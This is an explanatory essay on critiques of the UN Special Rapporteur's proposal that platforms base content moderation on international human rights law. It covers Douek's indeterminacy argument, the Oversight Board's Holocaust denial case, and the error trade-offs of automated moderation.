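# Critiques of the UN Special Rapporteur's human rights approach to content moderation

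## What did the Special Rapporteur ask companies to do, and why did the idea spread?

The human rights approach to content moderation is the proposal that social media companies should base their rules for users' posts on international human rights law, meaning the treaties that bind states on human rights and the decisions and guidance that interpret them. Content moderation includes both the rules and how a company enforces them, such as by removing a post, labelling it, showing it to fewer people or suspending the account that posted it. David Kaye, an American law professor and then the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, made the first comprehensive case for the approach in 2018. Many academics and campaign groups adopted it, and several large companies said they agreed. A smaller number of scholars have since disputed whether this body of law can do what its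 advocates hope.

By 2018 a few companies were writing and enforcing speech rules for billions of people, and they explained little of what they did. Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, called the result "platform law" and wrote that it fell short on clarity, consistency, accountability and remedy. Twitter banned "behavior that incites fear about a protected group". Facebook separated "direct attacks" on people from merely "distasteful or offensive" content. Kaye thought both formulas too subjective to work as rules. Civil society groups told him that platforms had taken down evidence of war crimes and posts that challenged hate groups, while threats against women and minorities continued. Moderators often had minutes to decide. Platforms might delete a post without telling its author, and Facebook and Instagram allowed appeals only against account suspensions. Companies published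 figures on removals requested by governments, but very little on removals under their own rules.

Some of this was already changing. In *U.N. Special Rapporteur's Latest Report on Online Content Regulation* (2018), a review written when Kaye's report appeared, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek noted that within a few months Facebook had published its internal guidelines, announced a new appeals process and released its first enforcement numbers. She called such changes patchwork and saw them as an attempt to get ahead of regulation. Commercial interest also shaped where companies focused their attention. In Myanmar, hate speech fuelled ethnic violence while Facebook spent fairly little on moderation. Sri Lanka's government struggled to get the company to respond to viral hate speech until it blocked most social media in the country.

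Governments, meanwhile, were pressing companies to remove more content. Germany had passed a law with heavy penalties and very short deadlines for removing illegal content, and Kenya's election guidelines gave platforms 24 hours to take down accounts spreading "undesirable" political content. Officials also reported posts to companies as breaches of the companies' own terms of service. Removal under national law generally applies in one country, while removal under the terms of service generally applies everywhere, so a government could use a vague company rule to get content removed more widely than its courts could order.

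The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints experts called Special Rapporteurs to report on a country or a theme; they work voluntarily and are not UN staff (UN News, 2024). The freedom of expression post dates from 1993. Its holder monitors violations, identifies trends and makes recommendations, according to *HRC59*, a briefing by the Geneva human rights organisation GICJ. Nobody has to follow those recommendations, and a Special Rapporteur cannot fine a company or order it to restore a post.

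### What the 2018 report proposed

Kaye visited the headquarters of Facebook, GitHub, Google, Reddit and Twitter, and received submissions from 21 states and 29 other bodies, only one of which was a company. He mainly recommended that companies treat human rights law, rather than national laws or their own interests, as "the authoritative global standard" for freedom of expression on their platforms. He called this "human rights by default". He asked companies to write the relevant principles directly into their terms of service and community standards. Most had relied on broad appeals to the needs of their "community".

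Kaye therefore asked companies to explain their rules in detail, with enforcement data and examples of real cases that would build up into something like case law for users to consult. Companies should assess the effects on human rights before changing a policy or product. This extended to how they ranked users' feeds, developed automated tools and decided whether to enter a new national market. They should consult the people affected, particularly in the global South, where participants in his consultations felt neglected by companies. Anyone who lost a post or an account should get notice, reasons and a way to appeal. If a wrongful removal had done damage, restoring the post might not be enough, and the remedy could include an acknowledgment or a financial settlement.

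Kaye knew that companies would object to the cost of hearing appeals on every decision. He therefore proposed that several companies could share an independent "social media council", modelled on the press councils that hear complaints against newspapers.

He also called on states to let courts decide whether expression is lawful and to refrain from requiring platforms to monitor or filter posts in advance. He still supported "smart regulation" that focused on transparency and remedies rather than on viewpoints.

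### The three-part test and Article 20

Kaye wanted companies to adopt standards from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), which 170 states had ratified by 2018. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. Under its third paragraph, a state may restrict that freedom only if it shows that it has met three conditions.

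*Legality.* A state's restriction must be "provided by law", which means a public rule, properly adopted, and precise enough to limit the discretion of whoever enforces it. Companies do not legislate, so Kaye adapted the condition to say that users should be able to predict with reasonable certainty which posts will break a rule. The invented rule fails this test because "misleading" could describe a post that recommends bleach as a cure for malaria, but also a complaint about a doctor or an early trial result that later proves wrong. The company could instead write "Do not recommend swallowing or injecting a poison as a treatment", and publish examples of posts it would remove and posts it would leave up.

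*Legitimacy* requires a restriction to serve an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The rewritten rule passes because it protects public health. It would fail if the company's only reason were that advertisers dislike appearing next to quack cures. This test suits companies less well than states, because a business, unlike a state censor, has legitimate commercial reasons for curating its service.

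Under *necessity and proportionality*, the company must show that the restriction is likely to protect health and that no milder measure would be enough. Kaye's examples of milder measures include warnings, age limits and cutting off a post's advertising income. A post urging parents to give their children bleach probably calls for removal, because a warning label would leave too much danger. A post asking whether bleach works as a cure may need only a label and a link to medical advice, and permanently banning its author would be grossly disproportionate. Many posts fall between these two, and for them the test is more useful for identifying what the company must justify than for deciding what it should do.

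Article 19 allows a state to restrict some speech, while Article 20 requires it to prohibit propaganda for war and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The second category is narrower than hate speech in the everyday sense, because an insult to a religious group does not by itself incite anyone to act against its members. Kaye added that a ban on speech in this category must still meet the three conditions of Article 19. He accepted that the volume of hateful posts might lead companies to restrict some with no clear link to incitement, but he wanted them to state their grounds and show that each measure was necessary. He returned to the problem in a 2019 report on online hate speech.

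### How duties written for states reach companies

The Covenant binds the states that ratified it, and companies cannot become parties. To apply human rights standards to companies, Kaye relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. Their three pillars are the state's duty to protect human rights, the responsibility of business to respect them, and remedies for abuses, which involve both.

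Respecting human rights requires a company to do more than obey local law. The company should make a public commitment at the highest level, investigate the harm its activities cause or might cause, consult those affected, act on its findings and offer redress. Where national law conflicts with international principles, it should honour the principles as far as it can.

The Guiding Principles give companies a general responsibility towards human rights, and the Covenant defines the right to free expression. Neither text applies the three-part test to a company's own content rules. Kaye added that step by asking companies to let the standards that bind state regulation of expression also guide their decisions about content. Companies could consider the size, structure and function of their platforms when judging what was necessary. His main reason was the companies' "overwhelming role in public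 life globally". The argument has force as a claim about what companies ought to do, but the Guiding Principles are not legally binding.

### Six advantages

Douek welcomed the 2018 report but warned that human rights law was not a single or settled body of rules. Her later, longer paper, *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (Douek, 2021), is the central critique of the proposal. It begins by granting six arguments in the proposal's favour.

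Human rights law could give moderation some of the legitimacy it lacked. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in 2019 that his company had too much power over speech. Human rights norms offer a standard that most of the world's states have consented to and that no company wrote. They are also global, so large platforms, which prefer a single set of rules for all countries, can draw on them without imposing one country's law on everyone else.

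A third advantage is a common vocabulary. People who will never agree on whether a post should stay up can still argue about whether a rule is clear or a penalty excessive. Douek thinks such public reasoning earns a decision some respect even from those who dislike it. The vocabulary also gives staff inside a company recognised terms for objecting to a plan.

Douek considers human rights law strongest when a government demands censorship. A company can then reply that removing a post would violate rights the government has agreed to uphold, which is a stronger argument than saying the post complies with the company's own rules. In August 2020 Thailand ordered Facebook to block a group of one million members that criticised the king, which is a crime there. Facebook invoked human rights law when it announced that it would challenge the order. But it still blocked the group inside Thailand,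 so the episode is better evidence that the law gives companies grounds to protest than that it makes them refuse. The case also concerned a state's conduct, and it is often much easier to decide whether a state has broken its obligations than to work out how a private company should apply the same law to its users.

The fifth advantage is fair process, meaning transparency, reasons for decisions, appeals and remedies. Activists had long pressed companies for these, and they are easier to apply to businesses than rules about which speech to allow. But Douek doubts that platforms handling so much content could give every case an individual hearing.

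The last reason the idea spread was the lack of a better alternative. National laws are a poor basis for worldwide rules, and the companies' existing policies rested on no particular principles, so human rights law could be the "least-worst option" without being perfect.

### From early statements to Khan's last report

Platforms took up the idea quickly. In a 2018 chapter on the need for globally applied speech standards, Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, rejected any single set of laws as their basis and, as Douek observes, did not even consider human rights law. But on 12 September 2019 Bickert announced revised values for Facebook's community standards, and the company promised to look to international human rights standards when weighing them. Douek cites this announcement and a post of 10 August 2018 by Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, among the signs that platforms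 did or would build human rights law into their moderation. In March 2021 Facebook (renamed Meta later that year) adopted a corporate human rights policy that committed it to the Guiding Principles. By then it had also created the Oversight Board, which reviews selected moderation decisions using human rights standards.

In *A framework of first reference* (2021), the Danish think tank Justitia proposed human rights law as the first reference for moderating hate speech and disinformation, but acknowledged that applying it to private companies raised a "plethora of challenges and dilemmas". Open dissent was rare. The approach gave campaigners a standard to hold companies to. It also helped companies answer the charge that they invented their rules, at a time when governments were threatening to write those rules for them.

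Irene Khan, who succeeded Kaye in 2020, ended her term less hopeful about voluntary commitments. In 2025 her office sought evidence on "recent backsliding on human rights commitments by major companies", a phrase quoted in the reply from CELE (2025), a research centre in Argentina. Her final report, *Freedom of expression in new frontiers* (A/HRC/62/67), went to the Council in June 2026. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of 'Crisis of Expression'*, Khan criticised large technology companies for relaxing moderation and cutting independent fact-checking without adequately studying the effects on human rights. She found a lack of political will but no gaps in human rights law, and she called for independent regulation of platforms and effective requirements for companies to examine their impact on rights.

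At a press conference held by OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, Khan asked for "smart regulation", a phrase Kaye had used, from regulators free of political influence. She also wanted governments to break the dominance of the largest companies, though she warned that states often use regulation to censor. Kaye had addressed companies at length and told states to leave judgments about lawful speech to the courts, while Khan described her last report as "a higher level picture to governments". The two positions are compatible if regulators check how companies make and apply their rules, and judges decide whether particular posts are legal. But Khan expected less than Kaye had from companies acting on their own.

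On 7 July 2026 the Council appointed Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez of Mexico to succeed her (Universal Rights Group, *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council*, 2026). By November he was consulting on his priorities. In one response, *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur*, Anjum (2026) wrote that the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, still uses the Guiding Principles as its reference point for both governments and business.

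### Douek's question

Douek's 2021 article opens with the question of why such "legendarily growth-obsessed companies" so readily accepted human rights law when advocates wanted to use it to restrain them. Khan's complaints have made that question more pressing. Douek does not think concern for human rights fully explains the companies' acceptance, because companies that cared enough could have done much more without waiting for a legal framework. They could have disclosed more about their services, hired more moderators and treated them better, or relied less on algorithms that reward engagement.

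Douek argues that companies made the commitment largely because it would not significantly constrain their operations. In her view, the law leaves them wide discretion in many, if not most, difficult cases, and advocates who overlook this help them gain legitimacy they have not earned. She calls her critique sympathetic. She shares the aim of restraining private power over speech and rejects as "archaic" the view that private companies owe no duty to the people whose rights they affect.

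## Does human rights law tell a platform what to remove?

Douek proposes a practical test of whether human rights law restrains a platform. It does if a company lawyer who consults the law before writing a rule feels compelled to adopt a policy that the company would not otherwise have adopted. If not, the company has gained little more than a respectable way to describe its decision. Douek thinks this is the usual result, because the law is clearest where almost everyone already agrees, for example that inciting genocide is wrong. The objection from indeterminacy is that the law tends to allow several incompatible answers in disputed cases, where users most need an outside limit on the company's power.

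The test counts only changes in the rules, but Douek accepts that reasoning in public has some value even when a rule stays the same. A law can also exclude some options without determining which of the others a platform should adopt. For example, the Covenant's requirement that rules be precise and published counts against Twitter's old ban on behaviour that "incites fear about a protected group", whatever replaces it. The dispute is therefore about how much choice the law leaves to platforms.

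Douek's claim that the law is clearest where people agree holds up fairly well. *But Facebook's Not a Country* (Benesch, 2020) describes a Facebook post from the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka that called for killing all Muslims, even children. Six days after a user reported it, Facebook replied that it broke no rule. Human rights law gives campaigners another standard to cite against such a failure, but Facebook had misapplied a principle it already accepted.

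The claim that human rights law is unsettled fits nudity less well. Douek cites Facebook's removal of 35.7 million items for adult nudity between April and June 2020. She acknowledges that human rights law would protect most such material, along with most spam and bullying, from a state ban. The law gives states a fairly clear answer here, but a platform that followed it would become unusable for many people. A company's lawyer may therefore find the law either unsettled or settled in a way that suits only governments.

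### Holocaust denial before the ban

Human rights law gives a platform no clear answer on Holocaust denial, even though the question is narrow and the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, has addressed it twice. France had made it a crime to question the existence or scale of the crimes against humanity recognised at Nuremberg. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the Committee found that France had not violated Article 19 by convicting an academic under that law. In General Comment 34 (2011), its guide to Article 19, the Committee stated that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. Douek thinks a company could reconcile the two by treating the later text as a development of the law, but the company would have to defend that reading itself.

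In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had not breached the European Convention, a separate regional treaty, by convicting a politician for Holocaust denial. A platform operating in Germany must decide whether the ban on Holocaust denial is a legitimate local law or the kind of censorship that human rights law should help it resist. Douek suspects that Germany's history makes this choice easy, and expects many harder ones elsewhere.

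The legal scholar Evelyn Aswad took a firmer view. *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online* (2018) examined whether Twitter would have to change its hate speech rules to comply with Article 19, and concluded that companies could and should ground their rules in that standard. Douek reports that Aswad also argued human rights law could have given Facebook the justification it had struggled to find for leaving up posts that deny the Holocaust. In her view, Germany could not use the European Court's rulings to excuse a ban that the Covenant forbids.

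Facebook had been demoting Holocaust denial but for years refused to remove it. In 2020 the #StopHateForProfit campaign made removal one of its main demands. On 12 October that year Facebook banned content that denied or distorted the Holocaust. It cited rising antisemitism and a survey in which almost a quarter of American adults aged 18 to 39 said that the Holocaust was a myth or had been exaggerated, or that they were not sure. Twitter announced a ban within days, and YouTube had announced one in 2019.

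If Aswad was right, the law gave Facebook a good reason to keep its old policy, but Facebook changed the policy under public pressure. This is stronger evidence that the law lacks force than that it is unclear, since companies can ignore clear rules too. It would be better evidence of indeterminacy if competent readers applied the same texts to the same ban and reached incompatible conclusions.

### How the Oversight Board applied the three-part test

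The Oversight Board provided such evidence in January 2024 with *Holocaust Denial* (2024), a decision about an Instagram post from September 2020 in which the cartoon character Squidward presented "fun facts" about the Holocaust. The post questioned whether six million Jews could have died and claimed that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. Users reported it six times, including twice after Meta banned Holocaust denial, but Meta removed it only after the Board selected the case. The Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave the post up and also reviewed the ban itself under the three-part test.

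The Board found the rule clear enough to satisfy legality. Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* defines denial to include content that doubts or minimises the number of victims or the methods of killing. But the Board criticised Meta for dropping the word "distortion" in 2022 and for listing denial under "harmful stereotypes", a heading that does not fit every instance. Instagram's own guidelines did not mention Holocaust denial. The Board also ruled that Meta may remove a post that predates a rule, because Meta continues to publish it, but should not penalise the account of someone who posted when the content was allowed.

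The members agreed that the ban had a legitimate aim. It protected Jewish people's right to equality and their freedom of expression, because intimidation can drive them off the platform. It also protected the dignity of the dead and the rights of their relatives.

They disagreed about necessity and proportionality. The majority read General Comment 34 as allowing a ban that treats denial as an attack on a protected group. It thought that labels and warning screens, though useful, could not protect Jewish users as well as removal. Some members of the majority relied on *Faurisson*. Others no longer considered *Faurisson* valid and reasoned instead that a company may prohibit speech that a state may not, if it shows that the ban is needed and reviews it periodically. They argued that the worldwide rise of antisemitism made the ban necessary.

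A minority condemned Holocaust denial but considered this reasoning inconsistent with ten years of UN practice. It noted that the lead drafter of General Comment 34 had confirmed that the comment effectively overruled *Faurisson*. The majority had also invoked the UN convention against racial discrimination, which requires states to outlaw the spread of ideas based on racial hatred. The minority replied that the committee monitoring that convention wants bans on genocide denial only where the statements clearly amount to incitement. It added that Meta had never publicly shown that removal was the least intrusive tool available. If Meta could not show this, the minority said, it should admit that its rule departed from UN standards and explain why.

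A company has to act on the legal materials as they stand, and a body created to apply them could not agree on whether the leading case was still good law. The law may still have an answer despite this disagreement, and the minority plainly thought it did. Advocates argue similarly that governments' failure to meet their obligations does not make those obligations unclear.

The Board's decision also rested largely on Meta's own rule. The Board held that the ban was consistent with Meta's human rights responsibilities. It did not hold that Meta would have breached them without an explicit ban, although several groups had urged it to find that the law required removal. Facebook could therefore have cited the Covenant to justify both leaving denial up in 2019 and taking it down in 2021. The law fails Douek's test on that central choice. It was clearer about publishing the rule and not punishing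 people retroactively, which matters to anyone whose account is at stake.

### The conflict over upload filters

Regional human rights systems sometimes disagree about moderation methods too. According to Douek, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019) that EU law allows, and may sometimes require, automated filters that block content as users upload it. But a former freedom of expression rapporteur for the Americas and Argentina's Supreme Court have both read the American Convention on Human Rights as forbidding prior restraint, meaning the suppression of expression before publication.

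The legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*, identified the conflict and concluded that Article 19 is "compatible with two inconsistent ways of managing users' uploads". This does not strictly follow, because one of the two regional systems may have departed from the Covenant. Nobody could tell which, since no decision had applied Article 19 to upload filters when Douek wrote in 2021. Either way, a company faces much the same practical difficulty. It could filter uploads in Europe and not in Latin America, but it would then lose the single global rule that made human rights law attractive to it.

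### Duties written for states

Some of the difficulty comes from asking companies to apply tests designed for governments. Kaye's 2019 report on online hate speech tried to make the tests more usable. He recommended measures short of removal, such as blocking a post in one country or reducing its reach. He also wanted companies to have to show publicly that a restriction was necessary, and to explain in advance any differences between their rules and international standards.

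The last recommendation is realistic, but it allows a company to depart from the standard if it gives reasons. Kaye also conceded that companies are not in a government's position to assess threats to national security and public order, and said they should restrict hate speech on those grounds only when a state issues a legal order. That leaves companies to judge three of the Covenant's five permitted aims: protecting the rights and reputations of others, public health, and public morals. Douek doubts that they are competent to do so. They may not know how far a post has damaged someone's reputation offline. During the Covid-19 pandemic, even the health authorities they relied on gave conflicting guidance. Executives in California are also poor judges of public morals in India.

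Molly Land, who writes on human rights and digital platforms, questions how far human rights law should reach. Douek quotes her as writing that it "cannot be the case that every content moderation decision" should face human rights scrutiny. A private forum can favour some subjects and viewpoints in ways a state should not. Land and another scholar, Emily Laidlaw, would make a platform's obligations depend on its dominance or its influence on democracy. This sensibly separates Facebook from a gardening forum, but leaves the obligations of platforms in between uncertain. Reddit, for instance, "quarantined" Holocaust denial, and Douek asks whether its smaller size gave it more freedom to do so.

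Benesch, who directs the Dangerous Speech Project, accepts that human rights law does not fit companies as written and tries to adapt it. She goes through the permitted aims for restricting speech one at a time.

| Permitted aim | How Benesch would have companies use it |
|---|---|
| National security | Never on their own initiative; obey a state's legitimate order and resist a spurious one |
| Public order | Only to prevent severe disruption, such as mass violence |
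| Public health | Readily, because health disinformation crosses borders |
| Public morals | With adjustments for local norms, on the advice of local non-government councils |
| Rights and reputations of others | Against harms such as libel and the publication of private details, but not against every insult |

Benesch would let a company remove posts to protect public order, while Kaye would have it wait for a legal order, which may never come if the government supports the violence. A company following Kaye could still remove the posts to protect the rights of the people under threat, so the two approaches may often lead to the same result.

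Article 20 needs more repair. According to Benesch, its ban on war propaganda covers only wars of aggression and so excludes civil wars. Its ban on incitement covers nationality, race and religion, but not gender, sexual orientation or caste. To decide where incitement begins, lawyers often use the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document from a project launched in 2012. It lists six factors for deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm, including imminence.

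Benesch considers imminence a poor standard online, because by the time mass violence is imminent, a company is usually too late to prevent it. Intent is also hard to establish, since the author of an inflammatory post may want violence while the people who share it do not, or the other way round. Symbols also change meaning. Douek gives the example of Pepe the Frog, a comic-book character that became an antisemitic symbol and later a pro-democracy emblem in Hong Kong. Benesch suggests testing instead for "dangerous speech", which she defines as expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or join in violence against another group. This test would let companies step in earlier, but it covers more speech than the Rabat factors do, which strengthens the case for measures milder than removal.

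These proposals are reasonable, but the treaty requires few of them. Benesch herself warns that applying the law without further interpretation could make moderation more confused. So she largely accepts Douek's account of the law as it stood in 2020, but believes that experts could improve it.

### Opposite lessons from the same texts

Critics who agree that human rights law is a doubtful guide disagree about where it would lead companies. Some fear that it permits too many limits on speech. When Facebook consulted on its plans for the Oversight Board, some participants objected that the law was inconsistent and would protect speech too little (Aswad, 2020, *To Protect Freedom of Expression, Why Not Steal Victory from the Jaws of Defeat?*). John Samples, writing for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, noted that Article 20 instructs governments to ban "hate speech" while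 American courts say the government may not. He found the implications for moderators unclear. Article 20 is narrower than the phrase "hate speech" suggests, but it does conflict with American law.

The Future of Free Speech project, run by Justitia, derives narrow limits on speech from the same Covenant. It told the Oversight Board that Meta should remove Holocaust denial only when it directly incites violence under Article 20. The American Jewish Committee told the Board that Meta's human rights responsibilities required it to remove Holocaust denial.

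Aswad argues in *Taking Exception to Assessments of American Exceptionalism* that much of the disagreement between supporters of UN standards and supporters of the First Amendment comes from misunderstanding how far those UN standards protect speech. The example of Holocaust denial partly supports her argument, because General Comment 34 is closer to American law than to German law. But the Board's majority read the same comment and upheld a ban on Holocaust denial.

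### Which rulings should count?

Aswad would remove many of the conflicts by ranking the sources. As Douek reports, she argues that the UN Guiding Principles point companies to international human rights law, and that regional treaties and courts are not part of it for this purpose. A company would then not have to reconcile *Pastörs* with General Comment 34, or Europe's position on filters with that of the Americas. Her approach also stops a company from choosing whichever regional ruling suits it. Douek replies that regional treaties are by definition international law, and that without them the Covenant's broad wording leaves many gaps. Regional rulings may also differ because of local circumstances.

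Kaye has answered the complaint that the law is too general by pointing to the many decisions that apply it. He wrote that companies have "ample jurisprudence to draw from" and listed the European and Inter-American courts, African regional courts, national courts in democracies and the UN's own bodies. A lawyer can learn a good deal from these decisions about what counts as a disproportionate penalty.

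The two replies are in tension because Aswad gains consistency by setting aside much of the case law that Kaye relies on, and Kaye's longer list brings the contradictions back. Kaye's 2019 report offers a partial compromise. As Douek describes it, the report does not allow regional interpretations to justify departing from decisions under the Covenant. Companies could then use regional rulings to fill gaps but not to override the UN standard. That would settle *Pastörs* in favour of General Comment 34 but leave upload filters unsettled, because the Covenant's interpreters had yet to rule on them and the regional systems conflict.

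### Di Stefano's reply

Di Stefano (2025) gives the fullest recent defence of the law in *International human rights law in content moderation and the risks of 'misdiagnosing' its limits*. She grants that human rights law offers no clear-cut answers on content moderation, but argues that this is how it adapts. The European Court of Human Rights has lowered the threshold for torture and extended the protection of gay and transgender people. In 2024 it held that the right to private and family life obliges states to mitigate climate change. Earlier judges had not settled these questions either. She argues that critics mistake a period of legal change for a defect because they expect international law to come only from states and to give one correct answer to each question.

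Di Stefano argues persuasively that human rights law suits companies. Dvoskin had objected that advocates stretch the Guiding Principles by asking companies to protect speech on private platforms, which the law does not require even of states. Di Stefano answers that the Principles cover any action that reduces a person's ability to enjoy their rights, and a platform's moderation can plainly do that. The same reasoning explains why a company may need to act against speech that international law does not prohibit. The law generally protects false statements, for example, but disinformation can still do serious harm during an election or an epidemic. Other businesses must also weigh competing rights. A company deciding how to leave a war zone, for instance, has to consider everyone its departure might hurt.

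Di Stefano agrees with Douek that the law is indeterminate but judges that indeterminacy differently. Douek calls this body of law young and expects its vague norms to become more definite over time, as those of the First Amendment did. They still differ on how much weight to give the years before that happens. A platform has to decide today what to do with a reported post, whereas a court can take years to develop a right. Di Stefano also acknowledges that her examples come from institutions with a clear mandate from states. The European Court used the law's flexibility to extend people's rights against governments, but a company interpreting the law for itself can use the same flexibility to keep its existing rule.

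## Can rights designed for individual cases govern automated moderation and AI?

Companies have to apply their rules to an enormous number of posts, and they leave many of the decisions to software. Human rights law, however, grew out of individual cases. A court or UN committee that applies Article 19 usually examines one person's words and the penalty for them. In *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, Llansó (2020) argues that a low error rate is not enough to satisfy this tradition, which also requires "individualized determinations by independent arbiters". Douek, who quotes this passage, replies that nobody can provide these for the billions of items that platforms might have to judge every day.

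Facebook removed 35.7 million pieces of content for adult nudity in the second quarter of 2020. If a person had spent two minutes reviewing each one (an assumed figure), the work would have taken 1.19 million hours, or about 2,300 people working full time for the quarter. Facebook could have hired that many, but this covers only one category on one platform, and a two-minute review by a company employee offers much less than a hearing before an independent arbiter. At half an hour per case, the same removals would have required about 34,000 people.

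The objection is weaker if arbiters hear only the cases that users bring to them. If one person in twenty appealed, hearings of half an hour each would require about 1,700 arbiters. Companies also tend to present automation as an inevitable result of their size. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, an article in *Big Data & Society*, answers that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should". A company partly chooses how large its platform becomes, so outgrowing its ability to treat users fairly does not show that it owes them less.

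### Choosing which mistakes to risk

Douek instead takes a systemic view of rights, judging a moderation system by its overall pattern of errors and safeguards. Early platforms mostly left users' posts alone, an approach she calls "posts-as-trumps". *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes a shift towards proportionality, which means weighing speech against other interests, and probability, which means accepting that enforcement will sometimes be wrong. System designers therefore have to decide which errors to risk.

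Douek considers this view better in principle as well as more practical. She argues that designers who expect errors will often end up with fewer than designers who assume they can catch and correct every one. She adds that American courts already think about procedure this way. In 1985 the US Supreme Court explained that due process rules depend on the risk of error across "the generality of cases", not on the result in any one case.

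In a hypothetical example, users publish 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 of which break a rule, and the company can choose between two filters.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Innocent posts removed | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of removals that are mistaken | 69% | 25% |

The strict filter makes 21,000 mistakes and the lenient one 6,000. A company that removed nothing would make 10,000, fewer than with the strict filter, so counting mistakes is a poor way to choose. The company has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Switching from the lenient filter to the strict one removes 3,000 more rule-breaking posts but also 18,000 more innocent ones, so it is worthwhile only if leaving up a rule-breaking post does more than six times as much harm as removing an innocent one. That is plausible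 for calls to kill members of a minority but hard to believe for nudity.

To pass the necessity test, the company must show that no milder measure than the strict filter would be enough. The lenient filter is milder but also less effective, so its existence does not settle whether the strict one is necessary. Adding human review might be a milder measure that is effective enough. If the strict filter catches everything the lenient one does, the two give different results for 21,000 posts, which people could check in 700 hours at two minutes each. A company that can pay for those hours has no good argument for removing all 21,000 automatically. For a billion posts, the same check would take 700,000 hours, and the company may have to choose between the filters.

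At that point the company must show that the strict filter is proportionate, and the law helps much less here. It places the burden of proof on whoever restricts speech, which favours the lenient filter when the company has no evidence of harm. But it does not set how many wrongful removals are justified to catch one more call to violence. Douek makes the same point about slurs. A platform whose software cannot distinguish a slur from its reclaimed use by the group it targets must decide whether to remove too much or too little. Removing both uses may protect the group from abuse but also silences some of its members.

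### Appeals and audits

Kaye hoped to make appeals affordable through shared bodies such as ombudsman schemes. Douek thinks even these schemes require a systemic view, because someone has to decide how much procedure each kind of case should get.

Kaye has since moved some way towards this. Kaye and Pielemeier (2020) accept in a Project Syndicate article that companies and regulators will make mistakes however clear the rules are. They want users to be able to appeal to independent bodies, with special consideration for vulnerable groups such as children and for people who serve the public interest, such as journalists. They would also take some decisions away from companies, and cite a French law under which judges quickly review alleged election disinformation.

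Other procedural duties take far less work than appeals. Software can notify every user whose post it removes. A company can assess a filter's effects once, before launching it, and publish error rates afterwards. An auditor who checked a random sample of 2,000 of the strict filter's removals would find about 1,380 mistakes and could estimate the error rate to within roughly two percentage points. The same sample size would be enough for a platform with a billion posts.

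Human rights standards already include duties that extend beyond individual cases. Article 19 is about individuals, as Douek says, but under the UN Guiding Principles a company should investigate the harm its operations cause as a whole. The European Union has made a similar duty compulsory by requiring large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) presents these assessments as a way to address the harm that moderation does to society.

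Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that the usual picture of platforms as courts applying rules to one post after another is misleading. She argues that correcting individual errors is not enough and that lawmakers should focus on the design decisions companies make before any case arises. A published response, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, disputes her description of earlier scholarship.

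A more serious difficulty for the systemic view is that a person whose post is among the 20,000 innocent removals gains nothing from learning that the filter performs well on average. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) write in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* that the harm is "no less severe if the same prediction undid an error elsewhere". The Covenant also guarantees a remedy to anyone whose rights a state has violated, and the Guiding Principles ask companies to offer redress. These are good reasons to keep individual appeals, and Douek's claim that they are insufficient does not imply that companies should abolish them. A company can choose its filter based on the overall pattern of errors and still hear appeals from people whose posts the filter wrongly removes. It should also let people who report posts appeal, since the 4,000 posts that the lenient filter misses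 may have victims too.

### The 2018 report on artificial intelligence

A right of appeal is of little use to people who do not know that software has made a decision about them. Kaye (2018) raised this problem with the UN General Assembly in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, a companion to his first report. He wrote that even experts may be unable to explain an algorithm's decision, and that companies change their systems frequently. Some companies were also beginning to let software handle users' complaints, but he doubted that this could provide an effective remedy because such software lacked discretion and independence.

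Kaye expected automated systems to remove too much, since doing so does a company little harm, and he expected vulnerable groups to suffer most. Instagram's DeepText tool had treated "Mexican" as a slur because its training data associated the word with "illegal". He also wrote that algorithms could not detect irony or evaluate cultural context. That was a fair description of the filters of 2018, but current language models are much better at both.

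The Special Rapporteur asked companies to tell users where software makes decisions, whether a person reviews them, and broadly how the system works. He said companies should publish how much content their AI removes, how often human moderators accept its suggestions, and how often users challenge removals and win. He also asked them to correct discriminatory training data and keep checking the results for discrimination, and he repeated his earlier call for impact assessments and public consultation.

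The report also called for outside audits and addressed companies' likely objection that these would expose trade secrets. An expert could hold the code in confidence, or a regulator could inspect it privately, as regulators in Australia and New Zealand do with gambling machines.

Most of these requests concern whole systems, so Kaye was closer to Douek's position than her contrast between individual and systemic rights suggests. The exception is his demand that humans review complaints from all users, which would be expensive.

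Kaye also said that governments should consult the public and assess an AI system's effects on human rights before buying or using it, and that independent experts should then audit it regularly. They should also require businesses to carry out assessments and audits, and prevent a few companies from dominating the field. Kaye was wary of a single comprehensive AI law and thought that rules for particular sectors might work better. He welcomed codes of ethics only as a supplement, because they lack the binding force of human rights law, which applies to every state.

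### When retraining changes the verdict

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a classifier's decisions depend on random choices made during its training. They took the most accurate of eight widely downloaded programs for detecting toxic text and retrained it 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. This number determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that performed too poorly and compared the other 35 on four collections of text.

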